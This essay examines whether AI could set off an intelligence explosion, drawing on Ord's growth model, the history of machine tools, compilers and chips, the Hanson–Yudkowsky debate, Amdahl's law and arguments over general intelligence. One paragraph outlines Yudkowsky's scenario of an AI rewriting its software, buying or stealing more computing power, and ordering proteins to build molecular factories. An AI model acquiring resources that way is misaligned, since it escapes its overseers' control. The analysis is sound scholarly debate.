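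Much of the debate is about whether $r$ is above 1, and measurements of it are still rough. But the initial speed can matter just as much for claim C. If $r$ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes one month, the first ten doublings take about two years. If $r$ is 2 but the first doubling takes 20 years, the first ten take 66 years. So a loop that explodes can be much slower than one that doesn't, at least over the range people care about.

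Because $A$ is efficiency, a thousandfold increase in it gives a thousand times as many AI researchers in the model, but they are no cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion and says that researchers have yet to model an explosion of intelligence itself. He suggests the model may be something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making AI more intelligent. That seems right if AI can do all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, progress could be slower than the model predicts.

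### Why the model reaches infinity

Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will become infinite. The infinity appears because the equation has no upper limit and assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. In the example with $r = 2$, the eleventh doubling takes 11 days, which is impossible if the improvements come from new AI models and a new model takes three months to train.

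But an upper limit doesn't necessarily make the rise small or slow. Suppose software can never exceed a million times its starting efficiency. Growth might still follow the equation closely for the first ten doublings, which take 40 months, and slow only later. Exponential growth is often a good description of a process that eventually levels off, and Ord thinks the same could be true of faster growth.

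Later in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he replaces the smooth curve with separate rounds of improvement. He calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose that $A$ starts at 1 and grows at a rate of $A^2$ a year. On the smooth curve, $A$ becomes infinite after exactly one year. If AI instead improves once a year by the same rule, each round adds $A^2$ to $A$:

$$1 \to 2 \to 6 \to 42 \to 1{,}806 \to 3{,}263{,}442.$$

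After one year $A$ has only doubled. It reaches three million in the fifth year, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite time. For $A$ to become infinite by some date, the rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough, as in Solomonoff's example. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that AI developers could make the rounds arbitrarily short.

He considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI takes over and shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off. If this is right, returns may change along the way, so measuring $r$ above or below 1 at one stage doesn't establish whether growth will accelerate later.

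Ord also points out that progress could become dangerously fast without any explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

A quantity can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, this average becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right has only reached 100%. The AI might still be worse than people at other things, such as learning a new skill.

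### Software, chip design and chip production

So far we have assumed that the hardware stays fixed, but AI could also help to improve or produce chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can improve the software used to build and run AI, design better chips, and help to manufacture more of them. The first type of explosion relies on software alone, the second also relies on better chips, and the third uses all three loops.

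Ord gives a range of seconds to decades for how long these loops take. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, in seconds. A better way to do pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months to develop. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. The quickest loops also seem to have the least room for improvement. An AI that keeps redesigning its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same will probably run out of useful changes soon.

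Software is therefore the most likely route to a quick takeoff, because nobody has to wait for a new factory. But growth in hardware can keep a weak software loop going. If computing power grows at a steady rate $g$ and $r$ is below 1, the growth rate of software efficiency in the equation eventually settles at

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,g.$$

With $r = 0.5$, software efficiency eventually grows as fast as computing power. If computing power doubles every year, so does software efficiency, whereas on fixed hardware each doubling would take twice as long as the last. If AI also made computing power grow faster, the combined loop could accelerate even though the software loop alone would slow down.

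In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI uses the fast loop to get to the slower ones. It first rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to more computers. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict the structures of proteins. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories that make much faster processors. AlphaFold has since predicted protein structures, but the scenario still requires that an AI can design working molecular factories and that these can be built much more quickly than today's chip plants.

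## Tools that already help to build better tools

People have used tools to build better tools for centuries. Lathes, compilers and computer chips have all helped to make their own successors, and none of these feedback loops has turned into an intelligence explosion. Some sceptics take this as evidence against the claim that human-level AI will quickly become superintelligent, since it isn't obvious why AI should be different. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the work in the old loops still needed people.

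### Machine tools

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal, such as a lathe. Engineers need accurate parts to build an accurate one, and those parts usually come from machine tools. According to Hackaday's *The Precision Upon Which Civilizations Are Built* (2018), early engineers solved this problem by designing machines that could make parts more precise than the machines themselves.

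James Watt worked out his improved steam engine in 1765, but for about ten years nobody could make a good enough cylinder for it. *English and American Tool Builders* (Roe, 1916) describes an 18-inch cylinder that was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in another, so steam leaked past the piston whatever Watt packed around it. In 1774 John Wilkinson built a boring machine with a heavy cutting bar that ran through the cylinder and had a fixed support at the far end. Two years later, Watt's business partner reported that a 50-inch cylinder was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. Steam engines could then power more machine tools.

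The London engineer Henry Maudslay improved screws in a similar way. A screw-cutting lathe uses a long "lead screw" to move the cutter along the metal, so any error in the lead screw ends up in the new screw. According to Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, which reprints Roe's chapter on him, Maudslay made his first lead screws by holding an angled knife against a turning cylinder of wood or soft metal, so the blade traced a spiral. He made hundreds this way and built the best into a lathe shortly before 1800. With such lathes he cut the most accurate screws anyone had yet made. One had 50 threads to the inch and a nut that gripped 600 threads at once. A nut that long averages out the errors in individual threads, which is one way a machine can be more accurate than its parts.

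Maudslay's workmen could also make flat surfaces without having a flat surface to copy. They rubbed metal plates together in sets of three and scraped away the high points. Two plates aren't enough, because they can fit each other perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow. Suppose that at some point the three plates rise above true flatness by $a$, $b$ and $c$, with negative numbers for hollows. If every pair fits, then

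$$a+b=0,\qquad b+c=0,\qquad a+c=0,$$

and the only solution is that all three are zero. (To get rid of twists, the workmen also have to turn the plates against each other.)

The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives the accuracy of one of Maudslay's lathes as several thousandths of an inch, or roughly a tenth of a millimetre. Roe dates most of the change in machine tools to between 1800 and 1840 and considers what came later mainly refinement, but accuracy kept improving. *Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* (Swyt 2001) reports that errors in ordinary precision machining fell from about 10 micrometres in 1920–40 to less than 1 micrometre from 1980. Errors in the finest processes, including ion beams and the printing of computer chips, fell from about 1 micrometre to between 1 and 10 nanometres.

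Progress at the finest scale may have levelled off since then. A 2021 review, *Estimation of Minimum Uncut Chip Thickness during Precision and Micro-Machining Processes*, gives a range of 0.8 to 8 nanometres for ultra-precision machining, almost the same as the range Swyt gave twenty years earlier. The two sources may not count the same processes, but little room for improvement remains either way, because a step one atom high on a silicon surface measures about 0.3 nanometres.

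This loop continued for two centuries and brought enormous gains, but it never led to runaway improvement. Better lathes let Maudslay make better screws but didn't improve his ideas, so someone still had to notice each remaining error and work out how to remove it. Engineers also needed a way to measure the error, and according to *Gauge Blocks*, machine tools developed faster in the nineteenth century than the technology for measuring what they made.

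### Compilers

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run. An optimising compiler also looks for faster instructions that do the same job. Compilers are programs too, so programmers can run an optimising compiler on its own code to make the compiler faster.

Suppose programmers have an old compiler and have just written the code for a better one. They first translate the new code with the old compiler, which gives them a compiler that works well but runs slowly. They then use the new compiler to translate its own code and get a faster copy. A third round changes nothing, because the faster copy follows the same rules as the slower one. The programmers who maintain GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a test. If the copies from the second and third rounds differ, there is a bug somewhere. To improve the compiler further, someone has to think of a new optimisation.

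In 2008 Yudkowsky considered a more favourable case, a compiler that never has time to try every optimisation it knows, so that a faster copy finds more of them. Suppose the first round makes it 20% faster and each later round adds a fifth as much as the one before. Its speed then approaches

$$1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.2} = 1.25$$

times the original. However many rounds there are, it never becomes more than 25% faster.

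The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also discusses compilers in a 2021 New Yorker article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He concludes that the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more we examine its assumptions (quoted in Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). Chiang thinks an explosion would require a program that can recompile itself into a version that is smarter as well as more efficient, but compilers only make programs more efficient (as described in de Vries, *Until Its Time Comes*). He also doubts that a person with an IQ of 300 would know how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350.

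The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, replies that the step from 300 to 350 looks impossible only because it is so big. Going from 300 to 301 seems much easier, and fifty steps of that size would reach 350. This argument works if each step is about as hard as the last, but Chiang could reply that the steps get harder.

cowtrix's other reply is that developers don't have to understand an AI to make it more intelligent, because they can give it more computing power. That has been true of recent AI, and it answers anyone who thinks a mind must understand itself before it can be improved. But if people have to keep buying the chips, the AI isn't yet improving itself.

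A better reply to Chiang is that compilers are meant to preserve what a program does, while AI researchers routinely change what their systems can do. A better training method can produce a system that solves problems its predecessor couldn't, possibly including how to design training methods. Compilers show that a loop soon stops producing gains if it can only speed up a fixed procedure, but that is little evidence about a loop without that limit.

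EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, had no such limit. It solved problems with rules of thumb, and it had other rules for inventing and changing rules, which it could also apply to themselves. Its fleet designs for the war game Traveller won a championship against human players. But it eventually stopped finding useful changes, even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules. EURISKO supports Chiang's argument better than any compiler does, because it stopped improving even though it could change how it improved itself. But it was extremely simple compared with a human researcher, so it leaves open what a more capable program could do if it could also change its own rules.

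### Chips

Computer chips are the example closest to AI. Engineers write code that describes what a new chip should do. Software turns the code into a network of simple logical parts, decides where to put them and how to connect them, and simulates the result to find mistakes. This software runs on earlier chips, and nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand, so each generation of chips depends on the last.

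In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described this loop at the chip company Intel in 2010. Faster chips let Intel run better simulations and let its design software take over more work from the hundreds of people on each project. Naam calls Intel's people and computers together a self-improving superintelligence, but points out that it didn't take off. Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, as happens at most big technology companies.

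A company's growth is a poor measure of this feedback loop, though, because Intel could keep improving its chips and still run out of customers. A better measure is the cost of computation, which fell faster after 1980 than before, then more slowly again from the mid-2010s. Design software probably contributed to the faster fall, but we can't tell how much from Nordhaus's figures.

Chips also show that people can depend entirely on a tool that doesn't determine how fast they progress. Engineers still decide what to build, and a better design helps nobody until a factory can produce it.

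### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about loops of this kind in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another and plans to spend millions improving them this way. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements for its own developers. Once its costs are low enough, it will enter most of the world's industries at once and dominate them. Hanson asked readers what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

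He accepted that tools often improve one another, but thought these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change how fast the world economy grows. Yudkowsky commented that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard.

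The next day Hanson offered a real example. Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 that people use computers to become better at solving problems, including how to make better computer tools. He then led a skilled team that spent years trying to do this. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never said that his team might take over the world, but Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to carrying out UberTool's plan.

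The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson notes in his third post, *Friendly Teams*, that the team's tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubts that being able to see today's software in advance would have helped much. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asks why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to pull ahead of the world by improving its own tools if no small team of people could.

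Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's programme was "insufficiently recursive" because the tools left the human brain as it was. He wrote that no software had ever turned an ordinary user into another Engelbart. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but the writer still has to come up with the ideas. If Engelbart had expected a 20% gain because he overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, the actual gain would have been 2%.

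He also argued that a small team gets nearly all its progress from outside. Engelbart's team needed other companies' chips and electricity, and it couldn't improve those with a better mouse. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress rises by only

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005,$$

or half a per cent. To pull ahead of the world, a group would have to bring most of the work that drives its progress inside its own loop. A self-improving AI might be able to do this, in Yudkowsky's view, because it could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders had done.

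Yudkowsky suggested that a computer gives its user an advantage of about 10%. Hanson asked whether he really believed that a modern office worker had only this advantage over one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the gains that go into making still better tools, and that little office work contributes to those. Hanson seems right that 10% is too low for programmers, whose whole job is to write software and who would get much less done with punched cards. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on such a low figure, because computers could make programmers ten times as productive and still leave them to do the work that limits how fast tools improve.

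Engelbart's work is weak evidence for either side, because his team was small, lost its funding after a few years, and showed its inventions to everyone. A team that kept the same ideas secret and had funding for thirty years would have been a fairer test of UberTool's plan, though both men would presumably have expected it to fail.

### A loop that runs through society

Several readers objected that Engelbart's plan had worked, though not for Engelbart himself. One cited the internet, Google, and processors with two billion transistors, which nobody could design without earlier processors. On this view, computing as a whole became the UberTool, and society was the "company" that owned it. Another reader suggested that the explosion was already under way and that people hadn't noticed because they were part of it.

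Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that the mouse did take over the world, but through a slow, broad process that became part of ordinary economic growth. He also accepted that humanity is exploding compared with other species, but he wanted to keep the word "exploding" for things that are very fast compared with the people watching.

Chiang similarly thinks, as de Vries reports, that recursive self-improvement takes place in human civilisation as a whole and that individuals can't do it alone. De Vries mostly agrees but thinks this is a weak objection in the case of AI, since nobody plans to develop AI in isolation. AI systems learn from what people write, and researchers use them to find the next improvements. This is a good reply to the idea of a program improving itself in isolation. It does less to show that self-improvement will be fast, because a process that involves all of civilisation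 also includes its slowest parts.

Vinding develops this last point furthest. He argues that the newest tools have always helped to build the next ones, and that some already do things no person could, such as the calculations needed for a new chip. Human ingenuity is one of many components in this process. Even if there were a million times as many software developers, hardware production and energy would soon limit them, so progress would again depend on the whole economy. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but recent trends make him doubt that it will do so again.

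Vinding is right that superhuman machines have long helped to build better tools, but his question isn't quite the same as claim C. Better software on existing chips could make an AI superintelligent before it had much effect on the supply of steel or electricity. Vinding's conclusion holds only if AI runs into the limits of hardware and energy before software makes it superintelligent.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

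Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and a tool makes 90 weeks of the work instantaneous. The other ten weeks still take ten weeks, so the project goes ten times as fast and no faster. If the tool takes over a share $s$ of the work, measured by the time it used to take, the greatest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If the automated part becomes $m$ times as fast instead of instantaneous, the speed-up is

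$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/m}.$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if that part is instantaneous | Speed-up if that part is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 |

In the middle column, going from 90% to 99% speeds things up another tenfold, as much as the first 90% did. The limit disappears only at 100%. In the same debate, Yudkowsky makes a related point about factories that could build copies of themselves. A factory might make 90% or even 99% of its own parts and still have to wait for one expensive computer chip from outside.

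Tools could keep helping to build better tools without causing runaway progress because people still did part of the work. If a tool takes over 90% of the work of building its successor, progress can become up to ten times as fast. Beyond that, making the tool better at its own part no longer helps, because the pace depends on how fast people do the other 10%. Progress speeds up again only if tools take over some of what people still do.

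Hanson and Yudkowsky would both have predicted the history of lathes, compilers and chips. Hanson expects feedback loops to bring moderate gains because progress needs contributions from all over society. Yudkowsky expects the same of any loop in which people still do the thinking. The history refutes the idea that every feedback loop must explode, but it doesn't show whether a loop would explode if machines did all the work.

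The share of work that tools do is also easy to overestimate. Computers do almost all the work of designing a chip if work is measured by the number of calculations, yet this hasn't made chip design millions of times as fast. Without computers, engineers would have designed simpler chips and never attempted most of those calculations. When tools make one kind of work easier, people often do more of it and take on harder projects, so the part that only people can do may not shrink.

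A loop that stops at a hundredfold speed-up might still be enough for claim C, as Ord's point about fast but steady progress suggests.

### What would tell the two views apart

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what kind of work tools have so far left to people. If most of it is thinking, AI that thinks as well as the best researchers could take it over, and the speed-up would have no fixed limit. If much of it is waiting for factories and experiments, or for the small discoveries of millions of users, better thinking would remove only part of the delay. One could find out by recording how people at an AI company spend their time as AI takes over more of their tasks.

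Another test is whether one improvement makes the next one easier when the number of researchers and chips is fixed. In the growth equation, this means $r$ is above 1. EURISKO failed this test. A long series of improvements that came faster and faster, without extra people or hardware, would be evidence that AI is different from the older tools.

Yudkowsky's view that a single project could overtake the rest of the world also depends on the loop being local. If Hanson is right, the leading company will keep getting most of its progress from outside, and its rivals will stay close behind. If Yudkowsky is right, the leader's own AI will account for a growing share of its progress, and its lead will widen. But claim C could be true even if no project pulls ahead, since the whole industry could speed up together.

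The simplest measurement is how long a full round takes, from starting work on one AI system to finishing a better one. Suppose AI does 90% of a company's tasks almost instantly, but each round still takes half as long as before. By the formula, those tasks used to take only half the time, and the 10% that people still do took the other half.

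## Do superhuman single skills add up to general intelligence?

Lathes, compilers and chip-design programs each do one kind of work and leave the rest to people. This suggests an objection to the whole comparison with tools. A warehouse could hold a crane, a calculator, a chess computer and a thousand other machines, each better than any person at one task, but nothing in it could recognise a new problem, pick the right machines for it or design the next machine. Another superhuman machine would add only one more task. If AI progress works like this, it could continue for a century without producing a general intelligence or starting a runaway process.

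The history of tools supports this objection at least as well as it supports Legg's conclusion. Kelly's Wired essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) points out that machines as a class have long beaten people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of AI. Older AI systems fit this pattern. Deep Blue could not apply its chess skill to anything else because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, it lacked both the data and the architecture for other problems.

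### Winning on every dimension

Kelly also thinks that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weak compared with ours. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. Calculators and search engines also far exceed us on their own dimensions, but we don't call them superhuman minds because we do so many other things better. Kelly therefore expects AI to bring a wide variety of new minds, more like the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared, than a nuclear explosion.

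He is right that there may be no single scale, but someone who wins on every dimension doesn't need one. In the earlier example, an AI scored 90 at mathematics and 30 at reading people's intentions, against a person's 50 and 80, so the choice of weights decided who came out ahead. Suppose that the AI's second score rises from 30 to 85. Then

$$90w + 85(1-w) > 50w + 80(1-w)$$

for every weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the AI is ahead however much each skill counts. The same holds for a thousand dimensions.

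A machine could be worse than people at a few things and still be superintelligent. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, but that hardly limits what people can do to squirrels. A machine that outdid people at nearly everything that matters, despite a few weaknesses, would pass Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence, which compares results on problems people care about.

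Kelly's other argument is that no system can be the best at everything. Engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a mind built for it. If that is true, it is a problem for a generalist competing with specialised machines, but a superintelligence has to beat people, who are generalists too. A modern phone is a worse calculator than a specialised chip made with the same technology and budget, but it calculates far faster than a person, plays better chess and holds more maps.

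### The case for specialised AI

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, one of them the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, developed the argument from trade-offs further. They argue that people only seem general because we judge generality by what people can do. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him.

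Goldfeder and colleagues think AI should specialise because resources are limited. If a system divides a fixed amount of effort among more and more unrelated tasks, each task's share approaches zero. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same parameters. This effect is called negative transfer. AlphaFold did so well at predicting protein structures partly because its designers built and trained it for that alone. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match the best specialist at either task.

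Dividing effort among tasks is only this unfavourable if the tasks have nothing in common. A student who has learned algebra needs less effort to learn physics, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure. How much structure human skills share is an open question, and it matters more to the objection than the general principle that specialists outperform generalists.

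They propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns something new.

This goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match typical people, whereas this system could learn to beat the best people at anything. It might need a separate copy for each task, if learning one skill makes it worse at another, but a set of copies that covered every human task would come close to superintelligence in the usual sense. The case for specialisation is therefore about how to build very capable AI, and it gives little reason to think that such AI is impossible or a long way off.

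### Does general intelligence exist?

LeCun had already provoked an argument about this in December 2025, when he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the concept is "complete BS". According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he argued that people aren't generalists because they lose to computers at chess and can't do arithmetic as fast or as accurately as a calculator. Others use the same comparisons to show how far machines can surpass us. He said people are bad at chess because we don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

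Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He also found it more impressive that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering than that they play it imperfectly.

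Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A small calculation supports this. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs takes $2^{60}$ entries to write out in full. That is about $10^{18}$, at least a thousand times the usual estimates of the number of connections in a human brain. Few of these rules have any shorter description, so no brain could learn most of them.

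But hardly anyone would want to learn them, because almost all are random tables. Nothing meets a definition of "general" that requires them, and it would be odd to stop using the word for that reason. Hassabis's argument about Turing machines, by contrast, is too permissive. A cheap home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything, given the right program and unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. His point about inventing chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with limited brains.

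The two men disagree less about superhuman machines than their exchange suggests. LeCun's chess example supports claim A, that human ability is not a ceiling, because the machine surpasses people by lacking one of the brain's limits. His main doubt is about the method. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, the French business publication Alliancy reported in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He prefers systems that use a compact internal picture of the world to learn to predict how it changes. Hassabis, by contrast, now expects AGI, which he defines as the full cognitive range of the human brain, within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

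### What "no free lunch" proves

Goldfeder and colleagues rest part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no problem-solving method beats any other when we average their results over every possible problem. Suppose a program has to predict the twentieth coin toss from the first 19, and every sequence of 20 tosses is equally likely. Whatever the first 19 were, heads and tails are equally likely to come next, so no program can do better than guessing.

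In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky responds to an earlier use of this theorem. He points out that the real world is full of patterns, so some methods do well on many more problems than others. For example, after a million heads in a row, the next toss is far more likely to be heads than tails.

His example compares three ways of predicting a coin. A specialist always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

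$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the specialist is perfect. After 200 tosses, Laplace's rule is typically wrong by about 3 percentage points, which adds about 0.001 to its expected Brier score. If the coin instead lands heads only 7% of the time, Laplace's rule is still almost perfect after 200 tosses, but the specialist's expected score is worse by $(0.73-0.07)^2 \approx 0.44$.

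A person is more general still. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the probability of heads under Laplace's rule approaches one-third, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss.

The specialist does win at its own task, as we'd expect from the theorem, but the generalist does only slightly worse. The example favors generalists because there is only one number to learn about a coin. Predicting protein structures is far harder, and a generalist may do much worse than a specialist there. We can't work out how much worse from the theorem, because it is about an average over worlds that we don't live in.

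### Intelligence and its surroundings

Yudkowsky was replying to François Chollet, an AI researcher who has since co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3. In November 2017 Chollet published the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to his website, its message is that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of both intelligence and the behaviour of systems that improve themselves.

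According to MIRI's reply, the essay argues that intelligence is always specific to a body, an environment and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight limbs. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. If intelligence by itself brought great power, people with exceptional IQs would have achieved far more than they have. On this view, nobody can make an AI arbitrarily intelligent by improving only its "brain", because its environment would have to improve as well.

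Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience before it can deal with a new body or problem, but he denies that it must need a lot. People learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, though evolution never prepared them for either. AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program, started without any human games and surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. No person could have rediscovered centuries of Go strategy alone. The example is limited, as already noted for board games, because the program always receives the result of the game. It still refutes the general claim that a mind needs a culture's worth of time to get beyond its culture.

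Children may also have evolved to depend on company simply because they always had it. There was no selection pressure for them to develop alone, so we can't conclude that it's impossible.

Yudkowsky is also right about exceptional people. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as other people's, or ten thousand times as fast. His achievements came from a small advantage, so they are weak evidence of what a machine could achieve with a huge one. Yudkowsky also relies here on his view that the range of human intelligence is tiny. The slow progress of chess programs is some evidence against that view, but his reply requires only the weaker claim that machines can differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

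Chollet still rejects the idea that intelligence can grow without limit. He now describes it as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is almost a perfect sphere, further work makes hardly any difference. He treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence, much as Jennings does with his "super-equipped" systems. But a learner that needs as much experience as a person and gets through it a thousand times faster would acquire skills a thousand times faster, at least where it doesn't have to wait for events in the world.

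### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who argues against superhuman general intelligence should check whether the same argument would rule out people. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, yet it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate ever could. This leads to a positive argument that general ability might appear quite suddenly:

1. Little evolutionary time lies between people and the ancestors they share with chimpanzees, and the two species still share most of their genes.
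2. The most obvious change in the human brain since then is its size, which is about three times that of a chimpanzee's.
3. People can do physics, law and engineering, and chimpanzees can do none of them.
4. So a modest change to a limited mind may be enough to make it general, and the same could happen with AI.

If this is right, the warehouse is a misleading picture. Evolution changed something in our ancestors that made skills such as building rockets and writing contracts possible, rather than giving them each skill separately.

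As noted earlier in the discussion of sudden jumps, AI Impacts replies that natural selection did not select for skill in physics or engineering, and that our success may come mainly from sharing knowledge. Building on the first point, it suggests that breeding chimpanzees for skill at human tasks might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that did what we do, only somewhat worse. AI developers do aim at human tasks, so they should expect to see these intermediate stages.

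Its reply to the argument from brain size is that developers don't usually leave a cheap way to get large gains unused. If more hardware brings such big improvements, they will already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, AI gets the equivalent of a brain three times as large about every six months, or about 21 such increases in a decade. AI has improved enormously, but no single increase has had the effect that the argument attributes to the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and people. A future increase could still have that effect, since effective compute may be a poor equivalent of brain size.

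History also suggests that shared knowledge matters. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for almost all of that time people with brains much like ours had no writing, metal or wheels. A large brain alone was not enough to produce them. But this argument is less reassuring for AI, because a model trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge that took us so long to collect.

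AI Impacts says that further research could make the argument convincing. It would help to know which measures of individual ability show people far ahead of apes, and how much of human success those abilities explain.

### One model, many tasks

Modern AI also differs from the warehouse because one large model can now translate, write programs, solve mathematical problems and argue about politics, which Kelly could not have seen in 2017. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the team behind Google's Gemini models, says that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's systems AGI (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026). He still thinks they cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

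Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models get their breadth by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. In that sense, such a model is still a warehouse of specialised tools. But it also has a mechanism the warehouse lacked, learned in training, that selects which specialist to use. If the parts work together well enough to handle whatever people ask, the system is general in every way that matters to its users.

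A better test of generality is whether a system can deal with tasks it hasn't practised. LeCun likes a saying, based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do. He thinks current language models aren't intelligent by this standard, because their abilities come from stored knowledge and practised skills.

AI's rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 count against his argument, because the test consists of unfamiliar games on which a crane or a chess computer would have stayed at zero.

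However, even if the games are new, developers who know what this type of test looks like can prepare their models for it. GPT-6 Astra also scored far higher with OpenAI's own features for managing context than with the standard harness. This suggests that many of its errors with the standard harness came from losing track of information, and that it still needed help from outside the model. Even a perfect score would not make a system AGI, because these games take place on a screen, have a goal and can be finished, while someone who starts a new job may spend months working out what the goal is.

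Hassabis has suggested a much harder test, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is fairer than starting before Newton, because by 1911 Einstein had most of the pieces he needed. Passing would be strong evidence against an abstraction barrier, but failure would be much harder to interpret, since almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

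### Specialists that work together

Even if the objection is right and no single system ever becomes general, a group of specialists might still do everything a general system could. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can build an airliner even though none of its employees could build one alone.

The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Separate systems would each provide a service, such as translating documents or designing circuits, and some would develop new services. AI research is itself a collection of tasks: finding ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Specialised systems could take over these tasks one at a time, and AI would then help to improve AI without any single agent that improves itself.

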